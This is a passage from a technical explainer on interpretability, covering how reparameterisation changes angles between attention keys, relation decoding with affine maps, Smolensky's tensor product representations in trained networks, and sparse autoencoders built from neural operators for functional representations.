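| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths and distances; the size of a steering vector; a sparse autoencoder's squared error |

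A claim is stronger if it holds under more changes, and the same study can mix claims of different strengths. Andy Arditi and his co-workers computed a steering vector for refusal. In one experiment they added this vector to activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao, Li and Liu accept both results but point out that the first concerns a vector with a length and the second concerns a line.

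Researchers cannot choose the group arbitrarily, because some changes of coordinates leave the whole model's behaviour unchanged. Attention is the clearest case. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information the head moves between them.

Suppose the query is (2, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the keys are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we change the weights to divide the first entry of every query by three and multiply the first entry of every key by three, the query becomes (2/3, 1) and the keys become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The scores are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the head behaves exactly as before, but the cosine between the keys is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

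The same holds for any invertible matrix *Λ*. If it multiplies every query *q*, and the transpose of its inverse multiplies every key *k*, then

(*Λq*) · (*Λ*⁻ᵀ*k*) = *q*ᵀ*Λ*ᵀ*Λ*⁻ᵀ*k* = *q* · *k*.

Two models related in this way give the same output for every input, yet their keys can have very different lengths and very different angles between them. A statement such as "these two keys are at right angles" therefore describes one set of parameters, not the function the model computes.

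Many current models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. This allows fewer changes to the query and key coordinates, because each pair of coordinates can only be rotated and scaled as a unit. Different pairs can still have different scales, so cosines between keys still depend on the choice of parameters.

This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to their cosines. On two models that compute the same function, it could discard different tokens. Yao, Li and Liu do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they propose measuring the difference between two keys by the average of

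(*q* · (*k*₁ − *k*₂))²

over the queries that occur. This is how much an attention score changes, on average, when one key replaces the other. With the single query above, it is 4 both before and after the rescaling.

The argument does not undermine most of the evidence for directions. Probing and steering studies usually work on the residual stream, the activation to which each layer adds its output. Rescaling queries and keys does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject claims about angles there.

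One objection is that training produces one particular set of parameters, and its angles are facts about the model people use. Yao, Li and Liu agree, but reply that anyone generalizing from such angles must show that they stay the same across training runs. Jiang and colleagues' work on gradient descent gives some reason to expect stable angles at the last layer, but their theorem does not cover queries and keys.

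Another objection is that the proposal only relabels assumptions researchers already make, since Park and colleagues state which inner product they use. Yao, Li and Liu answer that spelling out the geometry makes disagreements more precise. For example, the dispute over whether meaningless categories also look orthogonal becomes a dispute over which inner product supports the claim.

### An approximation instead of a law

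Olah wrote in 2024 that if representations are not linear even in his broader sense, it is "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues quote this remark to explain why counterexamples matter. Barez and colleagues accept the counterexamples and defend the hypothesis more modestly. They conclude that it is close enough to the truth to be useful in some settings but does not hold everywhere. They cite linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as support for the weak reading, and onion and circular representations among the evidence against the strong one.

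An approximation can still make useful predictions. Smith, despite his doubts, cites sparse autoencoders as an example. The toy models of superposition gave theoretical reasons to expect many overlapping directions, which implied that a method like a sparse autoencoder should find interpretable ones. When researchers tried it, it often did.

Whether the weak reading is enough depends on the task. Smith distinguishes looking for examples from seeking guarantees. A plan to prove a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one needs the strong reading to be true, because the list would miss a dangerous feature in another format. A researcher who only wants to find out whether a model has some worrying feature can succeed if that feature is a direction, and enough features are directions to make the search worthwhile.

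## The case that relations and structure are linear maps

A network that reverses sequences of digits has to turn 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. If its activation were a sum of one vector per digit, 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would produce the same activation, because addition does not depend on order, and the network could not reverse both correctly. A sum of one vector per word would likewise give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same activation.

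A sum of fixed vectors can preserve order if each pairing of a digit and a position, such as "2 comes first", is its own concept. For sentences, 50,000 words and 20 positions give a million pairs, of which 20 are active in a 20-word sentence. By Vompa's estimate, a layer may be able to store a million concepts, but learning them is harder. If the vector for "dog as subject" is unrelated to the vector for "dog as object", the network must learn each one separately.

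Another approach is to use a matrix to represent a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, or a whole structure, such as the sequence 2, 1, 7. Matrices are linear operators on finite-dimensional spaces, while the functional representation hypothesis uses operators between spaces of functions.

### Relations as affine maps

Word-vector analogies treat a relation as a fixed offset. On the ring of seasons, no fixed offset takes every season to the one before it, but the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) does. It maps spring, at (0, 1), to winter, at (1, 0), and winter to autumn, at (0, −1).

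Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for maps of this kind inside language models. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should predict "trumpet". Let *s* be the activation on the last token of the name at a middle layer, and *o* the last-layer activation that produces the prediction. The model gets from *s* to *o* through many nonlinear steps, which the researchers approximated with an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector):

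*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*

To find *W*, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of *o* changes with each entry of *s*, and averaged it over eight example subjects. They estimated *b* from the same examples. *β* is greater than 1 because *W* alone underestimated how much *o* changes.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" approximated each relation with a linear map plus a bias, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*, from the subject's representation *s* to the object's representation *o*. It tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, on facts the model already got right. It measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. A plain offset, *o* ≈ *s* + *b*, did worse.

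To test whether the model uses this structure, they inverted the map. If *o*′ is the last-layer activation for a guitarist, then adding *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to Miles Davis's activation should make the model answer "guitar". On several relations, this edit worked about as well as replacing his whole activation with the guitarist's.

Other relations had no usable linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model computes these answers nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues say only that researchers have found no representation for this relation.

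### Why only some relations have a map

One likely factor is how often a model has seen the facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training text, for 24 factual relations. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of edits like the guitar one. Counts of the subject or object alone predicted success less well.

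Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average number of exposures passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at every stage of training the researchers checked, so the number of exposures mattered more than their timing.

Rare facts usually lacked a good map even when the model recalled them correctly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Some relations below the frequency thresholds also had good maps. Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequencies, so common facts may be easier to map for some reason other than their frequency.

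Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, trace much of the variation in the affine map's faithfulness to the subject's activation. In OLMo-3-7B, the map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers built a readout without using the relation. They averaged the Jacobian over other entities of the same type, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and applied the result to the subject's activation. They then measured how highly this readout ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

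A country's activation makes its capital prominent before the model is asked for it, while a person's activation rarely does this for the father's name. Frequency may matter for the same reason, if repeated exposure makes the object part of what the model encodes about the subject. A high faithfulness score can still be misleading. When asked where 91 people studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so a map can score well without identifying the institution.

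The maps are also less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of", which applies to both capital cities and dishes. This overlap makes the maps easy to compress. Stored separately, GPT-J's 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared model with under a million parameters gave more correct answers. Its accuracy on new subjects was modest, averaging 42% on a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

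A relation map therefore resembles a set of linear probes, so it largely fits the linear view. Each row of *W* is a probe vector, and its dot product with *s* gives one entry of the output. Where the map works, a linear function can recover the object from the subject's activation.

### Binding digits to positions

In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a solution to the problem of order, which relation maps do not solve. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (here, digits), each paired with a role (here, a position), and gives every filler and every role its own vector. The outer product *f* ⊗ *r* binds a filler vector *f* to a role vector *r* in a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *fᵢrⱼ*. The matrix for the whole structure is the sum of these products.

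For 2, 1, 7, let the digit vectors be *f*₂ = (1, 0), *f*₁ = (0, 1) and *f*₇ = (−1, 0). Let the position vectors be *r*_first = (1, 0, 0), *r*_second = (1, 1, 0) and *r*_third = (0, 0, 1). The three outer products are:

| Pair | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in first position | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 in second position | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 7 in third position | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
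| Sum, *M* | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |

The sequence 2, 7, 1 gives a different matrix, with rows (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the code preserves order.

To recover a digit, we multiply *M* by the dual vector for its position, which has a dot product of 1 with that position's vector and 0 with the other position vectors. For the first position, the dual vector is *u* = (1, −1, 0), and multiplying *M* by it gives (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), the vector for 2. Multiplying by *r*_first instead gives (1, 1), a mixture of 2 and 1, because the first two position vectors overlap. The dual vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) recover the other two digits. So the matrix is an operator that takes in a position and returns the digit there. As with the cat and French directions, the vector used to write a position differs from the one used to read it.

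Dual vectors exist only if the position vectors are linearly independent. The onion representation in small recurrent networks fails this condition. In its idealized form, the position vectors are single numbers, such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so no dual vector can isolate the second symbol.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether networks that nobody designed this way end up with such codes. They flattened *M* into one long list of numbers, vec(*M*), and fitted a network's activations with

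*h* = *W* vec(*M*) + *b*.

The researchers learned the filler vectors, role vectors, *W* and *b* by training. The first networks were recurrent and copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. When the researchers replaced a network's own activation with the formula's output, the network still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. The formula's *R*² on the activations was 0.94.

They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles. *R*² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the activation on the final period in three language models.

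These figures are stronger evidence for addition than for binding. The sentences used 77 nouns and five verbs, giving 159 word-role pairs. The filler and role vectors had enough dimensions for *W* to map each pair to a vector unrelated to the others, so the formula fits as well as one that treats "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate concepts. The unexplained variance in the language models probably reflects interactions between the words, which a sum over separate pairs cannot capture.

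A better test is to withhold some pairs while fitting the formula. If the vector for each pair is unrelated to the rest, a formula fitted to the other pairs cannot predict it. Zhang and McCoy withheld pairs such as "2 in first position" and tested the formula on sequences that contained them. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 82% to 100% across the networks. For the embedding models, *R*² was 0.95 on sentences with withheld pairs and 0.97 on the rest.

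*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) extended this test to seven large language models. It compared the formula with a strong baseline that identifies every word and places the familiar pairs correctly, but puts the remaining words in random order, so it is right one time in *n*! when *n* pairs are withheld. The formula did substantially better than this baseline for the period activations of all seven models, and in five of six tasks on GPT-OSS, the exception being arithmetic. This is the best evidence that the networks reuse a word's code across positions.

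The same study changed GPT-OSS's behaviour by editing roles. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the predicted vectors for "polite" as an object's adjective and added those for "polite" as a subject's adjective. The model then responded as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate across 31 types of edit to fillers and roles was 90%.

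### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy also derive four common interpretability methods from the formula. The simplest is the additive analogy. Changing 2, 1, 7 to 2, 5, 7 adds *W* vec((*f*₅ − *f*₁) ⊗ *r*_second) to the activation, because the other terms cancel. Adding the same vector to the activation for 3, 1, 0 gives the activation for 3, 5, 0.

Reversing the encoding gives a linear probe for a position. The probe subtracts *b*, applies an approximate inverse of *W* to recover *M*, multiplies by the position's dual vector and compares the result with each filler vector. Each step is linear or affine, so they combine into one probe. For the subject of a sentence, this constructed probe scored 100% on the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. On ModernBERT, the constructed probe scored 90% and the trained probe 99%. Both kinds of probe did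 badly on the first symbol in a GRU network that reverses sequences (57% and 59%), although substitution had worked almost perfectly there. The formula can therefore fit activations that a linear probe cannot fully decode.

A sparse autoencoder needs one encoder unit for each pair. For "2 in first position", the unit takes the dot product of *f*₂ with the filler recovered from the first position and applies ReLU. In the worked example, this gives 1 for 2, and 0 for 1 and 7. Autoencoders built this way had *R*² values between 0.92 and 0.99, slightly below those of most of the trained autoencoders.

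Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see which activations determine the output. The formula predicts the difference between the two activations, so the researchers could construct the patch without running the model on the second sentence. Across layers and tokens, the effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

This unification is useful, but it is not specific to tensor products, because all four methods would also follow from a sum in which every pair had its own unrelated vector. Zhang and McCoy take the success of the constructed probes as a sign that different positions share fillers, but the freedom in *W* weakens that argument. The withheld pairs are better evidence for shared fillers.

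### Hand-picked roles and flattened matrices

The researchers chose the roles themselves, so a flexible enough formula might fit any choice. McCoy and colleagues' comparisons largely rule this out. For a network that reverses lists, roles based on position from the end of the list fitted well, while roles based on position from the start fitted poorly. For lists of words in language models, 301 roles based on the preceding word worked much worse than 12 roles based on position.

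A good fit does not show that a network uses exactly the chosen roles, because different roles can imitate each other. For example, roles that count from both ends can imitate roles that count from one end. Intuition about the right roles can also be wrong. When sentence structure varied, word order described the period activations better than grammatical position did. Most of the tests used artificial sentences or tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance. In 2020, Soulos and co-workers had a network learn the roles, but they did this for recurrent networks on a synthetic task.

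The other objection is that a flattened matrix is still a vector. Because *W* is linear, the formula is the same as

*h* = *b* + the sum over all pairs of *W* vec(*f* ⊗ *r*).

Each role-filler pair contributes a fixed vector, so this is a linear representation in which the concepts are pairs. Zhang and McCoy accept this and present their hypothesis as a more structured form of the linear representation hypothesis. They add that, for a given role, this vector is a linear function of the filler. One matrix therefore turns the code for any noun into its code as a subject, and another turns it into its code as an object.

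This structure affects methods that look for separate directions. Before *W* is applied, the dot product of two flattened pairs is (*f* · *f*′)(*r* · *r*′). If the roles are orthogonal, so are "dog as subject" and "dog as object", even though they share a filler. A sparse autoencoder could assign them two unrelated atoms, and a steering vector computed from sentences with dogs as subjects might have no effect on the object.

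## The case that concepts are functions

In a tensor product representation, a network can reuse the code for a digit at every position in a list. Images and sound recordings also have positions, but far more of them. A sparse autoencoder gives each concept one number per input, which indicates whether the concept is present and how strongly, but not where it appears or how its strength varies across positions.

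Suppose a recording of 1,000 samples contains a click. The same click one sample later is a different vector, so an ordinary dictionary may need about 1,000 atoms to cover every moment the click could occur. *Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) replaces an atom's single coefficient with a function over the whole recording, whose value at each moment is the strength of the click there. The dictionary then needs only one pattern for the click, because the function shows where to place copies of it. The paper's functional representation hypothesis generalizes this idea, and stating it requires treating functions as vectors.

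### Functions as vectors

Here, a function assigns a number to every point of a domain, such as a stretch of time or the area of an image. An activation with *d* entries is such a function, with the whole numbers from 1 to *d* as its domain. Functions can be added point by point and multiplied by numbers, so they form a vector space. If the domain is continuous, the space usually has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite set of functions can produce all the others as weighted sums.

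A norm measures the size of a function. One choice is its largest absolute value, and another is the square root of the integral of its square. A Banach space is a vector space that has a norm and no gaps: if the members of a sequence get closer and closer to each other, the sequence converges to something in the space. A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product, such as

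⟨*f*, *g*⟩ = ∫ *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) d*x*,

which is the continuous version of the dot product.

Some Banach spaces have no inner product that matches their norm. Take *f*(*x*) = 1 and *g*(*x*) = *x* on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the norm be the largest absolute value. Then *f*, *g* and *f* − *g* have norm 1, and *f* + *g* has norm 2. Any norm that comes from an inner product satisfies

‖*f* + *g*‖² + ‖*f* − *g*‖² = 2‖*f*‖² + 2‖*g*‖².

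Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so this norm does not determine an angle between *f* and *g*.

Tolooshams and colleagues state their hypothesis for Banach spaces, which need not have an inner product. Testing whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore requires choosing one, and the choice affects the answer. With the integral above, the cosine between *f* and *g* is 0.87. Multiplying by 2*x* inside the integral, which gives more weight to the right end of the interval, raises it to 0.94. Park and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they adopted a causal inner product for language models. Tolooshams and colleagues compare learned concepts using ordinary cosines between values on a pixel grid, which corresponds to the unweighted integral.

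### Neural operators

A linear operator is a map between vector spaces that preserves sums and multiples. Applied to 2*f* + 3*g*, it gives twice its result for *f* plus three times its result for *g*. Matrices do this for lists of numbers. A common example for functions is the integral operator:

(*Kf*)(*y*) = ∫ *K*(*x*, *y*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

In *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025) derive a layer that acts on functions from an ordinary network layer. Output *j* of an ordinary layer is the sum of *Kⱼᵢfᵢ* over all inputs *i*. They replace the table of weights with a kernel, which is a function of two positions, and multiply each term by the spacing between neighbouring points. Without the spacing, the result depends on the number of grid points. If *f* and *K* both equal 1 on an interval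 of length 1, a plain sum gives 10 on a grid of 10 points and 100 on a grid of 100. Multiplying by the spacing, 0.1 or 0.01, gives 1 on both grids.

Neural operators are networks built from such layers. *Neural Operator* (Kovachki, Li and colleagues, 2021) developed them mainly to solve differential equations. A typical task is to predict how a fluid will move from how it is moving now. On a 256 × 256 grid, one of the paper's models took 0.005 seconds to solve a problem that took a conventional solver 2.2 seconds.

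A neural operator has three parts:

1. **Lifting** turns the few numbers at each point of the input into a longer list, treating each point separately.
2. **Kernel integration** is a series of layers. Each adds together an integral operator, a linear map that acts on each point separately, and a bias function, and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU.
3. **Projection** turns the long list at each point into the numbers of the output function.

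Only the integral operators move information between points. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), lifting is meant to put the data into a space where this exchange is easier to capture.

Kovachki and colleagues require a neural operator to accept any set of input points, to give an output at any point, and to approach a single operator as the grid gets finer, all with a fixed number of parameters. Standard convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights (the kernel) at every position, don't meet the last requirement. A kernel with weights for five neighbouring points covers a width of 0.4 when the spacing is 0.1, but only 0.04 when it is 0.01, so the layer responds to a smaller part of the input as the resolution rises. Berner and colleagues avoid this by defining the kernel as a function of distance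 and keeping its width fixed. Some error remains on any finite grid, but it shrinks as the grid gets finer.

When a kernel depends only on the displacement *y* − *x*, the integral operator is a convolution. It places a copy of the kernel at every point, scales each copy by the value of *f* there, and adds the copies. This is easier to compute after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Convolving two functions then means multiplying their transforms at each frequency. The method in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) learns the kernel's transform directly. In practice, researchers usually keep only the lowest frequencies.

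### The hypothesis

Let *Z* be a Banach space of codes and *X* a Banach space of data, both made up of functions on bounded domains. The functional representation hypothesis is that there is a linear operator *G* from *Z* to *X* such that every data sample has the form

*x* = *G*(*z*)

for some sparse code *z*. With *p* concepts, the code is a list of functions *z*₁, …, *zₚ*. Because *G* is linear, each concept makes its own contribution:

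*x* = *G*₁(*z*₁) + *G*₂(*z*₂) + … + *Gₚ*(*zₚ*)

The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which the domain of the codes is a single point, so each *z* is a number and each term is a multiple of a fixed vector.

A code made of functions can be sparse in two ways. Concept sparsity means that only a few of the functions are nonzero anywhere. Domain sparsity means that each of those functions is nonzero in only a few places. If each letter is a concept, a page of printed text is sparse in both ways, because the alphabet is small and each letter covers little of the page.

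The hypothesis is related to two of the earlier views, representation manifolds and tensor products. As a click moves through a recording, the data vectors trace a curve, so the click's time could be a value on a representation manifold. The manifold formula gives each concept one value at a time, though. A function can be nonzero at two moments and so describe two clicks of different strengths. In tensor product terms, the click is a filler and each moment is a role. If the operator is a convolution, the vector for each filler-role pair is a shifted copy of the same kernel, so a model that has learned to represent the click at one moment can represent it at any other.

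Nobody knows *G* in advance, so the task is to recover it from data. Tolooshams and colleagues write the true operator as *G_D*\*, where *D*\* is the set of true kernels, and look for learned kernels *D* that minimize

the average of ‖*G_D*\*(*z*) − *G_D*(*ẑ*)‖², with *ẑ* = *H*(*x*).

Here *H* is an encoder, which should approximately invert the true operator. The first term inside the norm is the data sample *x*, so training does not require the true code. Recovery succeeds when *D* is close to *D*\*. A small error alone does not guarantee this, because different kernels can sometimes rebuild the same data. Researchers can directly check whether *D* is close to *D*\* only on artificial data, where they know the true kernels.

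So far the evidence comes from signals and images rather than from activations inside a network. Tolooshams and colleagues expect the method to find more abstract concepts in activations, but they have not yet tested this.

### One bump in two places

The main version of the method is a sparse autoencoder built from Fourier layers. It processes an input in six steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the input.
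2. For each concept, multiply the transform by that concept's encoder weights, one for each frequency.
3. Invert the transform, which gives each concept a map of its strength at every place.
4. Keep the *k* maps with the most energy (the sum of their squared values) and set the others to zero.
5. In each remaining map, keep the *s* strongest places and set the others to zero.
6. Convolve each map with its concept's kernel and add the results.

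The last step gives the rebuilt input, where \* stands for convolution:

*x̂* = *D*₁ \* *z*₁ + *D*₂ \* *z*₂ + … + *Dₚ* \* *zₚ*

For a small example, take a ring of eight points, numbered 0 to 7, and a bump-shaped kernel with the value 3 at its centre and 1 at each neighbouring point. A bump of strength 2 at point 0 and another of strength 1 at point 4 produce the signal

*x* = (6, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2).

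The first three steps work as follows. Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 repeat the values for 3, 2 and 1.

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transform of the signal | 15 | 4.41 | 9 | 1.59 | 3 |
| Encoder weight | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Product | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Inverting the last row gives the map (2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has the right strengths in the right places.

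Suppose the model also has a concept for rising edges. Its encoder takes a tenth of the difference between each point's right and left neighbours and sets negative results to zero. This gives the map (0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6), with an energy of 0.46. The bump's map has an energy of 4 + 1 = 5, so a model that keeps one concept will keep the bump concept. With *s* = 2, it keeps both places and rebuilds the signal exactly. With *s* = 1, it loses the weaker bump and returns (6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2).

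The example works because each encoder weight is 1 divided by the kernel's value at that frequency, so the encoder exactly undoes the convolution. A trained encoder may not learn these weights. A simpler encoder could measure how well the kernel matches the signal at each point, which gives 22 at point 0, 12 at points 1 and 7, and 11 at point 4. Keeping the two largest values would then select point 0 and one of its neighbours, and miss the second bump at point 4.

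Choosing concepts before places can also cause mistakes. A map with the value 0.2 at 100 places has an energy of 4, while a map with a single value of 1.5 has an energy of 2.25. A model that keeps one concept and one place would choose the first map and then keep only one of its 0.2 values, discarding the 1.5.

Dropping high frequencies makes the kernels smoother. If the decoder in the example uses only frequencies 0 to 2 and their mirror images, the correct code produces about (5.2, 2.7, −0.4, 1.1, 3.0, 1.1, −0.4, 2.7). The bumps are still visible but less sharp. Dropping high frequencies filters out rapid noise when the real concepts are smooth, but it removes detail from concepts with sharp edges.

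Tolooshams and colleagues prove that if the model keeps every frequency and its kernels are limited to a short window, it computes the same codes as a convolutional sparse autoencoder and trains in the same way, apart from a constant factor in the learning rate. Any advantage over a convolutional autoencoder must therefore come from dropping frequencies, using wider kernels, or being able to change the grid.

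### Lifting as a preconditioner

A sparse autoencoder can also learn its dictionary in a lifted space. The derivation is simplest for ordinary vectors. A matrix *L* lifts the data to a space with more dimensions, where the model has a dictionary *D_L*, and a matrix *P* projects the result back. The rebuilt input is *x̂* = *PD_Lz*, with an error of *e* = *x* − *PD_Lz*. If the code *z* is held fixed, one step of gradient descent on ½‖*e*‖² with learning rate *η* changes the lifted dictionary to

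*D_L* + *ηP*ᵀ*ez*ᵀ.

The corresponding dictionary in the original space is *D* = *PD_L*. Multiplying the update by *P* shows that *D* changes to

*D* + *ηPP*ᵀ*ez*ᵀ.

Tolooshams and colleagues set *P* = *L*ᵀ, which turns this into

*D* + *η*(*L*ᵀ*L*)*ez*ᵀ.

The update for an autoencoder without lifting is the same except that it lacks *L*ᵀ*L*. This matrix acts as a preconditioner, meaning it changes the size and direction of each training step. For example, if *L* turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*a*, *b*, 0), then *L*ᵀ*L* has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and an error of (1, 1) changes the first row of the dictionary four times as much as the second. The same derivation works for the Fourier version, where *L* acts on the list of numbers at each point.

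The formula does not show that lifting makes training faster. With the codes fixed, the squared error has the same curvature for every row of *D*, so a single well-chosen learning rate works at least as well as any fixed matrix that scales the rows differently. Any further gain would have to come from training *L* itself or from how the codes change along with the dictionary. Tolooshams and colleagues observed faster learning with lifting and attribute it to lower correlations between atoms.

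Lifting has no effect if *P* = *L*ᵀ, *L*ᵀ*L* is the identity matrix, and every atom in *D_L* lies in the range of *L* (the set of vectors that *L* can produce). The second condition makes the two dictionary updates the same if their learning rates are equal.

The third condition is needed for the codes to be the same too. The encoder in the proof improves a code over many steps. At each step it subtracts a multiple of *D*ᵀ(*Dz* − *x*) and sets small values to zero. Substituting *D* = *L*ᵀ*D_L* gives

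*D*ᵀ(*Dz* − *x*) = *D_L*ᵀ(*LL*ᵀ*D_Lz* − *Lx*).

Because *LL*ᵀ leaves any vector in the range of *L* unchanged, the right side equals *D_L*ᵀ(*D_Lz* − *Lx*). An encoder working on the lifted data *Lx* would compute the same expression. Training preserves the condition because every update adds multiples of *Le*, which is also in the range of *L*. A matrix that maps (*a*, *b*) to (*a*, *b*, 0) meets all three conditions if the third coordinate of every atom is initially zero.

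### When only one code fits

Concepts can be recovered only if the data have a unique sparsest code. On a fixed grid, the functional model is a sparse sum of shifted copies of the kernels. Signal processing researchers call this convolutional sparse coding and have studied when its codes are unique.

The classical condition uses the coherence *μ*, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. A code is the sparsest one that fits the data, and the only one that sparse, if its number of nonzero entries is less than

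½(1 + 1/*μ*).

With a coherence of 0.1, this is ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, so the code can have up to five nonzero entries.

For long signals, this condition is almost useless. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017) point out in *Working Locally Thinking Globally* that with many kernels of length *n*, the coherence of all the shifted copies is at least about 1/√(2*n*). For kernels of 50 samples, this bound is about 0.1, so the classical condition allows only five nonzero entries in the whole signal, even if the signal is a million samples long.

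Papyan and colleagues solve this by counting nonzero entries locally. A stretch of *n* samples depends only on copies of the kernels at 2*n* − 1 neighbouring positions, and they call the part of the code for those positions a stripe. Their condition requires fewer than ½(1 + 1/*μ*) nonzero entries in every stripe instead of in the whole code. With kernels of 50 samples, a stripe covers 99 positions, and a million-sample signal can have about 50,000 nonzero entries if they are spread evenly.

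Tolooshams and colleagues use this condition for their own model. Concept sparsity limits how many kernels are active and domain sparsity limits how often each one appears, so together they control how crowded the code is. With a coherence of 0.1, there must be fewer than 5.5 active coefficients per receptive field, the part of the signal that can affect a single coefficient. They estimate this number as

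*r* = *ksh*/*m*,

where *h* is the length of a kernel and *m* the length of the signal. Three concepts that each appear twice, with kernels of 99 samples in a signal of 1,000, give *r* = 0.59. This is an average over a stretch of *h* samples, whereas the theorem limits the most crowded stripe, which is almost twice as wide. A low *r* therefore makes the condition more likely to hold but does not guarantee it.

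Smooth kernels suit the Fourier version best, but the uniqueness guarantee is weakest for them because a smooth kernel hardly changes when it moves by one sample. In an artificial dataset with ten wave-shaped kernels, Tolooshams and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.31 between different kernels and 0.98 between shifted copies of the same kernel. The corresponding limits are 2.1 and 1.01 active coefficients per stripe. The theorem uses the largest coherence in the dictionary, so it guarantees uniqueness only if each stripe has at most one active coefficient.

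The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with eight points, the bump and its nearest shifted copy have a cosine of 6/11, or about 0.55, which gives a limit of 1.4. Points 0 and 4 are in the same five-point stripe, so the code breaks the condition. The encoder still recovered the code exactly, because only one kernel was active and its effect could be undone at every frequency.

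The theorem also assumes that the kernels are already known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them. Tolooshams and colleagues note that existing theory on dictionary learning assumes that training starts close to the true dictionary. They know of no guarantee for a random start.

A self-contained theorem for continuous functions remains an open problem. Refining the grid does not lead to one, because the shifted copies of a continuous kernel become more alike as the grid gets finer. Their coherence and the limit on the number of active coefficients both approach 1.

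The meaning of "a few places" also has to change. If a function is nonzero at only two points of a continuous domain, its integral against any kernel is zero, so it adds nothing to the data. A continuous theory could instead use infinitely narrow spikes, which are not ordinary functions, or let each concept occupy a small fraction of the domain. It cannot define "a few places" by the number of active grid points, because that number depends on the grid.

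### Related methods

Convolutional sparse coding already describes a signal as a sum of kernels convolved with sparse maps. According to Papyan and colleagues, researchers had used it to detect patterns in images, identify instruments in music and reconstruct movements in three dimensions. The idea that a code should show where a concept appears is therefore not new for fixed grids. Tolooshams and colleagues add an operator that can work on different grids, and they limit the number of concepts and the number of places separately.

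Infinite-dimensional compressed sensing also treats data as functions. It recovers a function from a finite number of measurements by assuming that the function is a sparse sum of components fixed in advance, such as wavelets, with numbers as weights. The functional representation hypothesis instead uses functions as weights and requires learning the kernels.

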